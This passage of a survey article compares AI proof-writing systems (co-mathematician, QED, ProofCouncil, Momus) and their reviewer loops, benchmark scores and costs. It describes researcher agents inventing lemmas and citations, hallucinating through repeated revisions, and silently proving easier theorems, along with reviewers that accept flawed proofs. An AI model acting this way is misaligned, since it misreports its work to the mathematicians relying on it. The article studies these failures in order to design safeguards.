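The same unrepairable flaw can instead cause endless revision if the reviewers keep noticing it. The researcher revises the proof, and the reviewers reject each new version. A correct proof can get stuck in the same way when a reviewer keeps misreading one step. Over many rounds the reasoning becomes increasingly hallucinated, a pattern known informally as a "death spiral". Early users of the co-mathematician have learned to recognise this pattern and to trust a workstream's output less when it occurs.

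Zheng and colleagues don't explain why the reasoning gets worse. A likely reason is that the researcher has to submit something different every time. Once it runs out of sound repairs, it tries unsound ones, such as invented lemmas, and the reviewer objects to those too. Later rounds then deal largely with errors that earlier revisions introduced.

Dang and colleagues describe a similar standstill, which they call a cognitive plateau, and warn against using a reviewer's score to measure progress. A good new idea can lower the score because it leads to obstacles the old draft never reached. An orchestrator that relies on the scores may therefore abandon a promising change or let a hopeless run continue. When they removed the separate checking of claims from runs that had earned full marks, grades rose and fell sharply between checkpoints. In the examples they show, six of the altered runs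 ended below full marks, all with zero.

### Why more approvals can make both worse

Requiring more approvals to prevent false agreement can prolong disputes. Resubmitting a correct proof raises its chance of unanimous approval only if reviewers judge each submission afresh, and a reviewer that stays for the whole run may repeat its mistake. If each of five such reviewers has an independent 10% chance of raising a mistaken objection that no reply can change, 41% of correct proofs will fail to pass, however many rounds the loop allows.

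Longer disputes can in turn produce more false agreement. An additional reviewer makes it less likely that any particular flawed draft passes, but it also adds rounds, and its objections show the researcher which errors it can see. If all the reviewers share a blind spot, the extra rounds give the researcher more time to arrive there. (Unanimity has a further weakness when it combines with technical errors, as in Viva La Vida, another system from 2026.)

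Nobody has measured whether these effects outweigh the benefit of more approvals in the co-mathematician. Dang and colleagues did get better results by making each reviewer stricter. On 1,000 human-graded solutions, their strict reviewer wrongly passed 17.2% of the poor ones and wrongly failed 26.1% of the good ones. A version that received sample solutions, with rates of 26.9% and 8.8%, matched the human grades more closely but worked less well inside the loop. Strictness does little harm in their system because the system stops after a fixed budget and returns the best solution it has found, so a false rejection only leads to another attempt.

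### Which safeguards address which failure

To guard against endless revision, the workstream coordinator can escalate to a person instead of inventing another repair, and that person can supply a missing idea or end the work. However, Zheng and colleagues set no number of rounds after which the coordinator must escalate, so it has to recognise that it is stuck. They say that current models are far behind people at deciding what to do when a plan runs into unexpected trouble.

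Escalation does not prevent false agreement, because once every reviewer approves, there is no dispute to report. The margin notes and version history could help. The system is designed to highlight passages where the review stalled, so a reader can give extra attention to a lemma that passed only after a long dispute. Gergely Bérczi, who used the system on conjectures about the coefficients of certain expansions, noticed a key insight through a margin note and asked about it in the chat. But a reader has to take the notes seriously, and Zheng and colleagues observe that mathematicians tend to associate neat typesetting with rigor, even though language models also typeset bad arguments neatly.

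Tests give code a check that doesn't depend entirely on a reviewer's opinion. A coding agent can't mark a program as finished until its tests pass and a reviewer has accepted both the code and the expected results. Natural-language proofs have no comparable test. One could also reset the reviewers' memory between rounds, which ProofCouncil explores.

### The FrontierMath scores

The co-mathematician's best-known result comes from FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of research-level problems run by Epoch AI. Epoch entered the problems itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the work on them. The system solved 23 of 48, or 48%, while its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. The co-mathematician solved three problems that no previously tested system had solved and missed two that others had.

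Zheng and colleagues credit the combination of parallel workstreams, tools and enforced review. The comparison doesn't show how much the review contributed, partly because the co-mathematician and the base model had different budgets. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the standard test allows a model a million tokens and makes it submit an answer after 660,000. The co-mathematician had 48 hours and no limit on tokens or model calls. It could also search the literature and use Deep Think, which is stronger than the base model.

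Examples from an internal benchmark of 100 problems suggest that all of these contributed. On a question about tilings, the system succeeded because it could develop a larger program than the single models. On another, it found the exact statements of the theorems it needed. On a third, the reviewers pointed out several logical errors like those the single models had made, and the workstream corrected them. These are selected examples, however. Tier 4 also grades only final answers, so a system can earn a point with a flawed proof.

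The 48% score is out of date because many of the problems contained mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. After the revision, the co-mathematician scored about 76% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 73%, according to abvx's *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*.

| System | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
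| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 19% |
| AI co-mathematician | Original | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 73% |
| AI co-mathematician | Corrected | about 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 98% |

The last score comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026. Later that month, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that Astra had solved the last remaining problem, so Tier 4 can no longer distinguish between the strongest systems. The open Erdős conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom selected are still much harder for Astra. Lean checks the proofs there, so a wrong proof earns no credit even if the agents agree on it.

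## QED: repairing a proof, changing the plan or starting again

When reviewers keep rejecting a proof, the orchestrator has to work out why. The researcher may have made mistakes while following a good plan, the plan may have a gap, or the whole approach may be wrong. The AI co-mathematician lets its coordinator judge which it is and sets no limit on the number of rounds. QED, an open-source system for natural-language proofs, has a separate agent decide and limits how often that agent can choose each remedy.

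An, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed QED around seven ways they had seen language models fail at research-level proofs. They argue that the gap between models' benchmark scores and their results on open problems comes mainly from system design. If so, a better loop around the same model should close much of the gap.

### Seven failures and their countermeasures

| Failure | What goes wrong | Countermeasure |
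|---|---|---|
| Shared context | A model that reviews a proof in the session where it wrote it tends to accept its own reasoning | Researcher and reviewers run in separate sessions |
| Invented citations | The proof relies on a theorem that doesn't exist or that says something else | A reviewer opens each source and compares the wording |
| Effort spent on easy steps | Routine lemmas get full proofs, while the hard step gets "clearly" | The researcher marks the hard steps and must prove them in full detail |
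| Unstable plans | The researcher changes strategy whenever a step gets difficult | One agent writes the plan and another writes the proof |
| Unfocused checking | One reviewer checks everything and misses serious faults | Two reviewers have separate checklists |
| Altered problem statement | The proof is correct but proves an easier theorem | A reviewer compares the theorem with the task word by word |
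| Reliance on one model | The system inherits that model's blind spots | Several models write and review proofs |

QED requires citations to follow a set format so that they are easier to check. According to An and Ye's *QED*, the documentation published with the code, each citation must give the source's title, authors and web address, where the theorem appears, its exact statement and how the proof uses it. A reviewer should then be able to catch misattributed theorems like Aletheia's, but only if they can open the source, and many older papers and books are not freely available.

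The researcher has to put a tag around every original step that isn't routine and spell out each bound and case inside it. The reviewer decides independently which steps are hard. It objects to hard steps without a tag, and also to routine steps with one, since otherwise the researcher could tag everything. In round 1 of the vertex cover example, the whole proof depended on the unsupported sentence about two charges. The reviewer should reject that sentence if it has no tag, and tagging it would require the researcher to show that a third charge can't occur, which is false.

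To avoid relying on one model, QED can run the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google side by side. Each agent writes a proof and reviews all three proofs, and a selector picks the most promising one. The loop ends only if every reviewer passes that proof. However, none of QED's five successes, described below, used this option. Four ran entirely on OpenAI models and one entirely on Claude, so they provide no evidence that mixing models helps.

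### The six phases of review

QED's review has a fixed order:

1. **Problem statement.** The reviewer compares the theorem with the original task word by word. A changed quantifier, an extra hypothesis or a weaker conclusion fails the proof.
2. **Completeness.** The proof must cover every part of the problem and contain a real argument, not a sketch or a survey of the literature.
3. **Citations.** For each one, the reviewer checks that the link works, that the title and authors match, that the theorem is where the proof says it is, that the wording is the same, and that the proof meets all of the theorem's conditions.
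4. **Logical structure.** The researcher has to lay out the proof as a tree of subgoals under the main claim. The reviewer checks that the subgoals together imply the claim, that none depends on itself and that the proof resolves all of them.
5. **Extra rules.** A human expert can add requirements of their own.
6. **Step-by-step checking.** For every assertion, the reviewer quotes the justification, lists what it depends on, checks the logic and calculations, and records a pass, a fail or "uncertain".

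One reviewer handles the first five phases, and another handles the sixth only if the proof passes those five. The sixth phase takes a lot of compute, which would be wasted on a proof of the wrong theorem. In the vertex cover example, the round 2 proof about graphs with at most three edges per vertex would fail in phase 1, before a reviewer checked its correct but useless calculations. Algorithmist also has a reviewer for this kind of drift, but in QED a proof must pass the phase 1 comparison before any further review.

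The drawback of this order is that a proof with a broken link and a false lemma goes back to the researcher with only the broken link reported, and the false lemma is found a round later at the earliest. Huang and Yang's reviewer, by contrast, continues past an error to find as many others as it can. Since QED limits the number of attempts, the researcher may use one to fix a link in a proof that was going to fail anyway.

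Both reviewers start fresh each time, without the researcher's reasoning or earlier attempts. The researcher receives its last proof and the reports on it.

### The regulator

QED has two modes. In simple mode, the researcher rewrites its proof after each failed review until the proof passes or the loop reaches its limit, which is nine rounds by default. The researcher can change strategy with every rewrite.

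Decomposition mode, meant for harder problems, adds a planner and a regulator. The planner breaks the problem into intermediate claims and records which claims depend on which, how hard each one is and which are the key steps. Each claim must be precise enough to prove or refute, which rules out claims like "Show that the function grows slowly". The planner must also criticise its own plan. The researcher then writes a complete proof, and the structural reviewer checks that the proof follows the plan.

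If the proof fails, the regulator reads the reports and chooses what to do next:

| Decision | Diagnosis | What happens next | Vertex cover example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the proof | The plan is sound, but the proof contains errors | The researcher tries again with the same plan | The matching proof doesn't mention running time |
| Revise the plan | The plan has a gap | The planner changes it, and the researcher writes a new proof | The plan has no step showing that every cover needs a vertex for each chosen edge |
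| Rewrite | The approach can't work | The planner starts again | Greedy takes 34 vertices where 16 suffice |

Aletheia can only repair a solution or start again. Changing the plan is a useful third option for long proofs, where a missing lemma is too serious a gap for the researcher to patch but not a reason to give up the approach.

Each decision has a limit that the user can set. An and colleagues give the example of three proof attempts per plan revision, two plan revisions per decomposition and three decompositions. A run with these settings can produce at most

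3 × 2 × 3 = 18 proofs,

if the original plan counts as one of the two revisions. If the two revisions come on top of the original plan, the limit is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. One of the runs they list went through three versions of a plan within a single decomposition, which fits the higher figure, unless that run had different settings.

The limits also reduce the damage from a wrong diagnosis. If the regulator kept asking for repairs to the greedy proof, the plan would presumably have to change after three attempts, and the planner would have to start again after at most nine. The limits can't prevent the regulator from abandoning a good plan too early, but the planner can see earlier plans and why they failed, so it could return to one.

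Most successful runs stayed well within these limits. An and colleagues list 13 successful runs in decomposition mode. Ten of them succeeded with the first decomposition, and three of those ten passed review with the first proof.

### Eighteen research projects

Seven experts or groups of experts contributed 18 projects, each with one or more open problems. QED received the problem statements and no hints. It solved five projects:

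| Project | Field | Mode | Model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Probability | Decomposition | GPT-5.5 Pro | $1,000 |
| 8 | Probability | Decomposition | GPT-5.5 | $200 |
| 13 | Algebraic geometry | Decomposition | GPT-5.5 | $100 |
| 15 | Fluid equations | Both | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | $600 |
| 18 | Inverse problems | Simple | Claude Opus 4.6 | $50 |

These costs cover only the solved projects. An and colleagues do not give the cost of the 13 failures, so the cost per success was higher than the table shows.

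Project 6 is about a walker on an infinite tree in which every vertex has d ≥ 3 neighbours and a lamp. At each step, the walker randomly sets the lamp where it stands, moves to a random neighbour and randomly sets the lamp there. The question is how likely it is that after 2n steps the walker is back at its starting point with every lamp as it was at the beginning. QED proved that this probability is

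ρ<sup>2n</sup> · exp(−(π² (log(d − 1))² + o(1)) · n / (log n)²), with ρ = 2√(d − 1)/d,

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The first factor is roughly the chance that the walker returns at all, and the second is the price of restoring the lamps. The proof needs two halves, one showing that the probability is at least this large and one showing that it is no larger. The expert thought the result suitable for a specialist journal.

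Project 15 was about how fast a moving fluid can mix a dye. In one of its problems, the fluid moves in parallel layers and the dye doesn't diffuse. A standard measure of mixing falls towards zero as the dye mixes, and QED proved that this measure stays above c/(1 + t²) at every time t, for some constant c > 0. The proof splits the dye into waves along the direction of flow. The flow shifts each wave by different amounts in different layers, which preserves the wave's energy, while its fine-scale variation grows at most in proportion to t. At least half of the energy therefore stays at frequencies below a multiple of t², which gives the bound. *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* (An and Xu, 2026) includes the proofs with few changes beyond wording.

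Two of the successes need qualification. In Project 13, the expert who contributed the problem already had an unpublished proof when QED received it. QED's proof was different and the expert called it original, but the problem was not open in the usual sense.

In Project 18, the experts wanted a function that satisfies a list of conditions, for use in proofs about waves. QED found one in the first round and proved that it met them. The experts then realised that their conditions were too weak and allowed a degenerate solution. They strengthened them and told QED to continue from its first answer, and it found a function that worked. QED's comparison of statements could not have caught the mistake, because it was in the task itself, as with Erdős problem 75.

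The unsolved projects include some famous problems, such as whether a random path in three dimensions that never visits the same point twice typically ends much farther from its start than an ordinary random walk. The success rate of five out of 18 therefore would not carry over to a typical research question.

### Whether the design made the difference

An and colleagues gave the problems from Projects 6 and 8 directly to GPT-5.5 Pro, five times each. All ten answers left out essential steps. The Project 8 result is fairly striking, because QED had solved that problem with the ordinary GPT-5.5. But a single answer presumably uses far less computation than a QED run costing hundreds of dollars, and An and colleagues chose these two problems partly because QED had solved them.

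They also removed parts of QED one at a time on the same two problems:

- Without the fixed citation format, the researcher did not state the results it cited precisely. It sometimes misstated a theorem and then applied it wrongly.
- Without the citation check, one proof relied for a key step on a theorem found only in unpublished research notes.
- Without the tags for hard steps, the researcher worked out the easier lower bound and only sketched the upper bound.
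- In simple mode, it kept changing strategy and never wrote more than ten pages. The accepted proofs from decomposition mode were 20 and 15 pages long.

The last comparison is the most informative because simple mode is also a loop of writing and review. It suggests that repeated review was not enough for these problems and that a stable plan mattered. An and colleagues call the tests diagnostic, not statistically powered, and limit them to these two cases. They avoided larger tests because every variant would have produced more proofs for volunteer experts to read. The tests do not cover the separate sessions, the comparison of problem statements, the division between two reviewers or the use of several models.

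An outside test was less favourable to QED. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, compared their own system with QED and others on 51 published theorems in applied mathematics, mostly about optimization. All the systems used GPT-5.6 Sol to write the proofs, and GPT-6 Astra graded the results without knowing which system had produced them.

| System | Complete proofs (of 51) | Score with partial credit |
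|---|---|---|
| One direct prompt | 11 | 59.3 |
| Prompt with a request to self-check | 14 | 60.9 |
| QED | 9 | 62.2 |
| Rethlas | 16 | 67.3 |
| PACE | 20 | 75.2 |

QED completed two fewer proofs than a single prompt to the same model. The difference could be due to chance, but if system design were the main obstacle, one would expect QED to have done better. The test conditions may have hurt QED in particular. The systems could search only titles, abstracts and basic details of earlier papers, while QED's reviewer is supposed to find each cited theorem word for word in its source. The reviewer may have rejected sound citations, or the researcher may have spent its effort proving known results again. Rethlas, which also has a researcher and a reviewer, did much better under the same restriction, so the restriction doesn't hold back every loop. Miao and colleagues were also testing a competitor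 to their own system.

### Seventeen acceptances without an error

An and colleagues' strongest claim is that experts upheld all 17 proofs that the GPT-5.5 reviewers accepted. In the runs with those reviewers, QED produced 214 candidate proofs across all 18 projects.

Seventeen is a small number, however. If a share q of accepted proofs were wrong, the chance of seeing 17 correct ones in a row would be

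(1 − q)<sup>17</sup>.

This falls to 5% when q is about 16%, so the result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with errors in nearly one in six accepted proofs.

Even that bound assumes the 17 cases are independent, and they probably aren't. Proofs from one project use related methods, and one expert judged them all. An and Xu report that the fluid project alone produced 66 candidates and 14 accepted proofs. Adding one each from Projects 6, 8 and 13 would make 17, although the 14 may include some proofs that GPT-5.4 reviewed. In the extreme case where all the proofs in a project are right or wrong together, there are only four independent cases, and the upper bound rises to 53%.

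Some of the experts had also written with An, QED's lead author. Xu, who confirmed the 14 fluid proofs, wrote the paper about them with An. An and Ye's documentation for Project 18 lists Ye among the people who verified the proof. Their judgments may still be right, but confirmation by outside referees would be stronger evidence.

Whether one of the fluid proofs counts as correct depends on whether it had to answer everything An and Xu asked. They had asked QED to prove that one of its bounds was the best possible in a certain respect. They note that the AI "didn't fully understand the request" and print its argument anyway. They don't say whether the request was part of the problem statement. If it was, the reviewers accepted an incomplete answer, which phase 2 should have caught.

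If all 197 rejected proofs were flawed, the reviewers saw 197 flawed proofs and accepted none, so they probably accept fewer than 1.5% of flawed proofs. At a rate of 1.5%, they would still have about a one in three chance of accepting at least one in a run of 27 flawed proofs.

The 13 unsolved projects are perhaps the best evidence that the reviewers are reliable, because a weak reviewer has the most chances to err on problems that the researcher can't solve. Aletheia accepted a flawed solution to about 22% of the problems it failed to solve correctly. At that rate, the GPT-5.5 reviewers would have accepted a flawed proof in about three of the 13 projects, but they accepted none. QED's reviewers may well be more reliable than Aletheia's were in 2025, though they ran on a newer model and the problems were different.

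A reviewer can avoid accepting flawed proofs by rejecting almost everything, and QED's reviewers rejected 92% of the candidates. An and colleagues report no expert review of those 197 proofs, so the rate of false rejection is unknown. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* measured this rate for another strict reviewer, using 21 research-level proofs that experts had judged. That reviewer rejected all 10 flawed proofs but failed to verify three of the 11 correct ones because it lacked knowledge of conventions that specialists leave unstated.

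QED's sixth phase checks proofs in a similar way and could make the same mistake. A false rejection would do more harm in QED than in a one-off test, because the regulator would ask for repairs to a correct proof and, if the reviewers kept rejecting it, could discard the plan that had produced it.

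## ProofCouncil: reviewers with and without memory of earlier rounds

QED's reviewers have no memory of earlier rounds, while the AI co-mathematician keeps the same reviewers until they approve. A reviewer with memory can check whether the researcher has answered its objections, but it can also get used to a flawed argument. ProofCouncil, an open-source system built mainly at ETH Zurich, uses both kinds of reviewer and accepts a proof only if both approve it. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the system on ten problems that independent experts graded and on 30 that researchers sent to the team.

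### The roles and the acceptance rule

The researcher and the reviewer (author and critic in the paper) both run on GPT-5.5 Pro and can search the web and run code. The researcher keeps the proof, its bibliography, and a notebook of partial results and dead ends in three separate files. Once per round it can also send a question to a council of three models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and a task to a compute agent with specialised algebra software. The council members answer separately and are instructed to suggest other approaches and leave the checking to the reviewer. Algorithmist's Aha Catalyst has a similar job, but in ProofCouncil the researcher decides when to ask.

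```
each round:
    the researcher revises the proof and may mark it ready
    the stateful reviewer reads the new version
    if the stateful reviewer accepts it:
        a fresh reviewer reads it too
        if the fresh reviewer accepts it and it is marked ready:
            return it as solved
    every third round, the stateful reviewer loses its memory
```

The run also ends when it reaches its limit on rounds, money or time.

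The stateful reviewer has to reread the whole proof each time and note which of its old objections the new version answers. In the vertex cover example, a stateful reviewer that had asked about a third charge might be satisfied by the rule that passes that charge to another vertex, which is how false agreement begins. A fresh reviewer has no earlier question to settle, so it may be more likely to ask whether some vertex always has room for the charge. But it has never seen the graph on which the greedy algorithm takes 34 vertices, and would have to find it again.

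The stateful reviewer also loses earlier objections at a reset, because ProofCouncil keeps no separate list of them. The researcher must end an unfinished proof with a list of the remaining gaps, stating where each one is, what it has tried and what would close the gap. But because the researcher writes this list, it can leave out an objection that it wrongly treats as answered, and that objection can then be lost at the next reset.

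ProofCouncil withholds the researcher's comments on the latest revision from the fresh reviewer but includes the researcher's notebook as background, which could still expose the reviewer to the researcher's view of the proof.

### The second FirstProof batch

The organisers of FirstProof ran and graded their second batch themselves, in May and June 2026. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not yet published, with proofs of at most eight pages. According to *First Proof Second Batch*, each system could call only public models and had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human help. In earlier trials of up to 30 minutes, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the problems. The trials did not include GPT-5.5 Pro.

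Thirty experts graded the anonymous solutions, with two or three reading each one. A solution with a gap was to be graded "minor revisions" if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix the gap and nobody would need to check the fix. Otherwise it was to be graded "major revisions" or "reject". A correct proof could not be graded lower than "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

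Four systems took part: ProofCouncil, a system from UCLA, Princeton's Momus, and GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | Cost | Single query | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minor revisions | $49 | Minor revisions | $13 |
| P2 | Minor revisions | $86 | Minor revisions | $12 |
| P3 | Minor revisions | $712 | Rejected | $16 |
| P4 | Rejected | $951 | Rejected | $10 |
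| P5 | Essentially flawless | $313 | Rejected | $11 |
| P6 | No answer | – | Essentially flawless | $11 |
| P7 | Essentially flawless | $44 | Essentially flawless | $13 |
| P8 | Rejected | $321 | Rejected | $14 |
| P9 | Minor revisions | $36 | Minor revisions | $8 |
| P10 | Major revisions | $673 | Major revisions | $8 |

ProofCouncil did best, with six of the ten problems correct up to minor revisions. It gave no answer to P6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors, so Schmitt and colleagues leave that problem out of their analysis.

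ProofCouncil beat the single query most clearly on P5, the question of whether a heat equation with random forcing can have more than one long-run distribution. The single query cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which hid the main difficulty. ProofCouncil found a correct proof that differs from the human one and establishes a somewhat stronger result along the way.

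### Where reviewers and referees disagreed

On P10, a problem about von Neumann algebras, the reviewer with memory of earlier rounds accepted seven intermediate versions, and fresh reviewers rejected all seven. The referees' verdict supports the fresh reviewers. The referees thought the approach was right, but one estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair the proof.

Schmitt and colleagues suggest that a fresh review matters when a reviewer has seen earlier rounds. They may well be right, but the seven disagreements don't establish that memory was the cause, because a fresh reviewer reads only drafts that the stateful one has accepted. Suppose memory makes no difference and either reviewer rejects a flawed draft 90% of the time. Given 70 flawed drafts, the stateful reviewer would accept about seven by chance, and fresh reviewers would reject all seven with probability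 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48%. Ruling this out would require knowing how many drafts the stateful reviewer rejected, which the paper does not report.

The second review was useful in either case, but it isn't a complete safeguard, because it might wrongly accept any flawed draft that reaches it.

On P8, a wrong proof did pass. The problem is about matroids, which generalise linear independence, and the proof depended on an assertion that it credited to two published works. One proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the assertion is probably true but would take substantial work to prove. ProofCouncil's reviewer is instructed to check citations on the web, but it missed the faulty ones here. QED's rule that a citation must include the exact statement of the theorem might have exposed them. The proof from the single query also left out the crucial step and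 cited works that don't support it, so a second copy of the same model was perhaps unlikely to object.

Schmitt and colleagues later asked GPT-5.5 Pro to judge the P8 proof again. It partly identified the weak point but underestimated how serious it was, recommending only minor revisions. After seeing the human solution it changed this to major revisions, and after reading the referee reports it agreed that the central assertion was unproved.

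The reviewer rejected every version of the proof for P3, but the referees approved the final one, so this looks like a false rejection. In P3, non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is included in a total with probability p, independently of the others. The problem is to find every p for which the total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

With two equal weights, the inequality fails for every p between 1/2 and 1, because the total reaches p only if both weights count, and p² is less than p. With three equal weights, it fails for every p between 1/3 and 1/2, because at least two must count, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, also less than p. The hard part is proving the inequality for p up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k and, apparently for the first time, for p = 2/k with k ≥ 6. The contributors' own proof covers only p ≤ 10<sup>−46</sup>, and they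 suspect that the full range may be about as hard to prove as a conjecture open for almost 40 years.

The reviewer had instructions to accept only a complete answer, which neither ProofCouncil nor the contributors had. Schmitt and colleagues count the rejections as a failure of the reviewer, but I think the fault lies in the task, which didn't specify how complete an answer had to be.

ProofCouncil spent $712 on the problem, because no draft could satisfy its stopping rule.

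### What to return without approval

ProofCouncil submits its latest version even when gaps remain, and lists them. If it returned only the proofs it accepted, as Aletheia does, it would have submitted no answer to P3. Its answer to P4 states that it does not prove the theorem. The referees rejected that answer but credited it with progress beyond the existing literature.

Whether this is a good policy depends on what a wrong proof costs the reader. Suppose a correct proof is worth g, a wrong one wastes effort worth c, and an unapproved proof is right with probability q. Returning it pays off if q · g > (1 − q) · c, or

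q > c / (g + c).

The second batch had no penalty for wrong answers, so a system could only gain by submitting an answer. The third batch penalized them, scoring each problem from −1 to 1 with zero for no answer. If right and wrong answers get the extreme scores, a system should submit an answer only when its chance of being right is above about one half. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined five problems and solved three of the other five.

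For mathematicians, the effort of checking a solution, c, can be large. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told an audience that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions", according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. Honest labels reduce that effort. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a test of language models on randomly chosen conjectures, the model must label its answer a proof, a counterexample or unresolved. If the answer is unresolved, the model must state the strongest results it has established and the exact gap that remains, so a reader can decide whether the gap is worth their time.

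### The cost of two more problems

ProofCouncil solved six of the nine problems it answered, at about $350 per problem, while the single query solved four of the nine at about $12 per problem. ProofCouncil spent $215 in total on the four problems that both solved. It spent the other $2,970 on the five that the single query failed and solved two of them, so each extra solution cost about $1,500.

More computation does not always help. The UCLA system also used GPT-5.5 Pro and cost $4,799, but it solved the same five problems as the single query, which cost $117 for all ten.

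Nine problems are too few to establish that ProofCouncil is better. Both systems solved four and both failed on three, so they differ only on P3 and P5. If the systems were equally good, the same system would win both of those problems half the time. Solving six of nine problems gives a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 93% for the long-run success rate. If P6 is counted, where a user would have received nothing, the score is six to five. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the referees' judgments are subjective.

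The third batch supports the same conclusion. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists newer models for ProofCouncil, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems for $1,888, while a single query to Astra solved seven for $36. First Proof judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of Astra's. Excluding P6, the two batches together favour ProofCouncil by at best four problems to none. Equally good systems would produce a split this uneven one time in eight.

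Even a reliable advantage would not show that the review caused it, because in the second batch one ProofCouncil run cost almost as much as 30 single queries. A fairer test would compare ProofCouncil with 30 separate attempts and a reviewer that picks the best one.

### Problems from researchers

Before the second batch, Schmitt and colleagues collected 30 open problems, mainly from mathematicians at ETH Zurich. Three runs crashed. The people who had sent the problems gave feedback on 21 of the remaining 27 outputs:

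| Judgment | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Promising, but not fully checked | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No apparent errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Correct solution to an easier version | 2 |

No one reported a false proof of the problem they had sent. This is encouraging, but six outputs had not yet received feedback, and the team adjusted its instructions between runs in response to earlier results. The average cost was about $213 per problem.

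The two answers that solved easier versions of their problems got past several checks. GPT-5.5 Pro had screened each problem for clarity before the run, and the researcher is told to state its interpretation of an ambiguous problem at the start of the proof. But the reviewer is the same model as the researcher and reads the same problem statement, so it is likely to resolve an ambiguity in the same way. It also reads the researcher's interpretation, which may make that reading seem natural. A fresh reviewer is no more likely to catch this mistake, because the mistake doesn't depend on memory of earlier rounds.

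QED's word-by-word comparison can catch an added hypothesis, but not a misreading of unchanged words. Asking the person who posed the problem would be more reliable. The software behind ProofCouncil now makes this possible by letting a run pause to put a question to a human.

The team also tried three Erdős problems and made progress on number 539. This problem concerns sets of n different positive whole numbers. For every pair a and b in a set, a is divided by the greatest common divisor of a and b, and h(n) is the smallest possible number of different results. The published bounds put h(n) between about n<sup>1/2</sup> and n<sup>2/3</sup>.

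The lower bound has a short proof. Every ratio a/b is also a ratio of two of the results, because dividing a and b by their common divisor doesn't change a/b. The n numbers have at least 2n − 1 different ratios, and q results have at most q(q − 1) + 1, so q must be at least about √(2n). ProofCouncil improved the upper bound to

h(n) ≤ n<sup>1/2</sup> · exp(C√(log n))

for some constant C, which shows that 1/2 is the right exponent. Lean has verified the exponent, while people have checked the sharper bound. Béla Bollobás and Imre Leader had already announced, in a 2009 talk, that 2/3 was not optimal, but Schmitt and colleagues know of no written proof.

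### Repeated patching and Momus

ProofCouncil often kept trying to patch one gap without getting closer to a proof. The evidence is tentative because it comes from GPT-5.5 Pro's reading of the logs, but the design makes this behavior likely. Each round starts from the latest review, which directs the researcher to the same gap. Resetting the reviewer doesn't help, because the researcher's files don't change. ProofCouncil also has no equivalent of QED's regulator, which can order a new plan.

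The researcher can ask the council and the compute agent for help, and it did so in more than half of the rounds. The compute agent found counterexamples to several intermediate claims, and council members suggested useful ideas on P3, P5 and P10. Schmitt and colleagues think that running several researchers and reviewers in parallel would produce more varied approaches but would cost much more.

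Momus, the system by Dang and colleagues described earlier, starts with about four solutions and accepts one that gets full marks in three independent reviews. If none does, it takes the doubtful claims that would complete the best drafts and gives each claim and its negation to fresh solvers. If only one of the two gets a proof with full marks, Momus stores the proved statement as a lemma. Otherwise it records the claim as ambiguous.

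In the next round, all but one of the solvers receive the stored lemmas. The other sees only the problem, so that it can try a different approach. A proved negation is especially useful for preventing repeated patching, because it shows that the gap can't be closed.

On one olympiad-style problem, Momus made no progress for the first 60% of the run, then proved several claims and reached full marks. Without this step, its reviewer gave six points out of seven to a completely wrong solution. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Momus scored 87.6% on the 30 hard problems, at about $9 per problem. With Claude Opus 4.6 it scored 85.7%, compared with 23.8% for a single call to that model. These scores come from an automatic grader, and a single call uses far less computation, so the earlier comparison with a matched token budget is better evidence that separating out the claims helps.

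Momus did much worse in the second FirstProof batch, where it solved only P7. Timeouts corrupted at least four of its calls, so the result is weak evidence about the method. On P1 and P8 it tried to prove the wrong answer. The mathematicians who contributed P7 had themselves spent two or three hours trying to prove that a certain space always has a particular property, before they looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

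## Viva La Vida: faults in acceptance and in shared memory

Technical failures like Momus's timeouts are harder to notice when a loop records them as rejections. In Viva La Vida, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, failed calls made approval impossible in most reviews, yet the runs looked normal. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) found this fault by logging every model call in three runs on an open problem in coding theory. They also found that the system stored criticism of failed proofs as lemmas.

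### The open problem

Alice wants to send Bob a message, but an adversary can erase some of the bits. Bob can see which bits are missing. An ordinary error-correcting code protects the message by encoding it as a longer string, called a codeword. If there are many possible messages, at least two codewords differ in only about half of their positions. If the adversary erases those positions, Bob can't tell the two messages apart, so no ordinary binary code for that many messages tolerates the loss of more than about half its bits.

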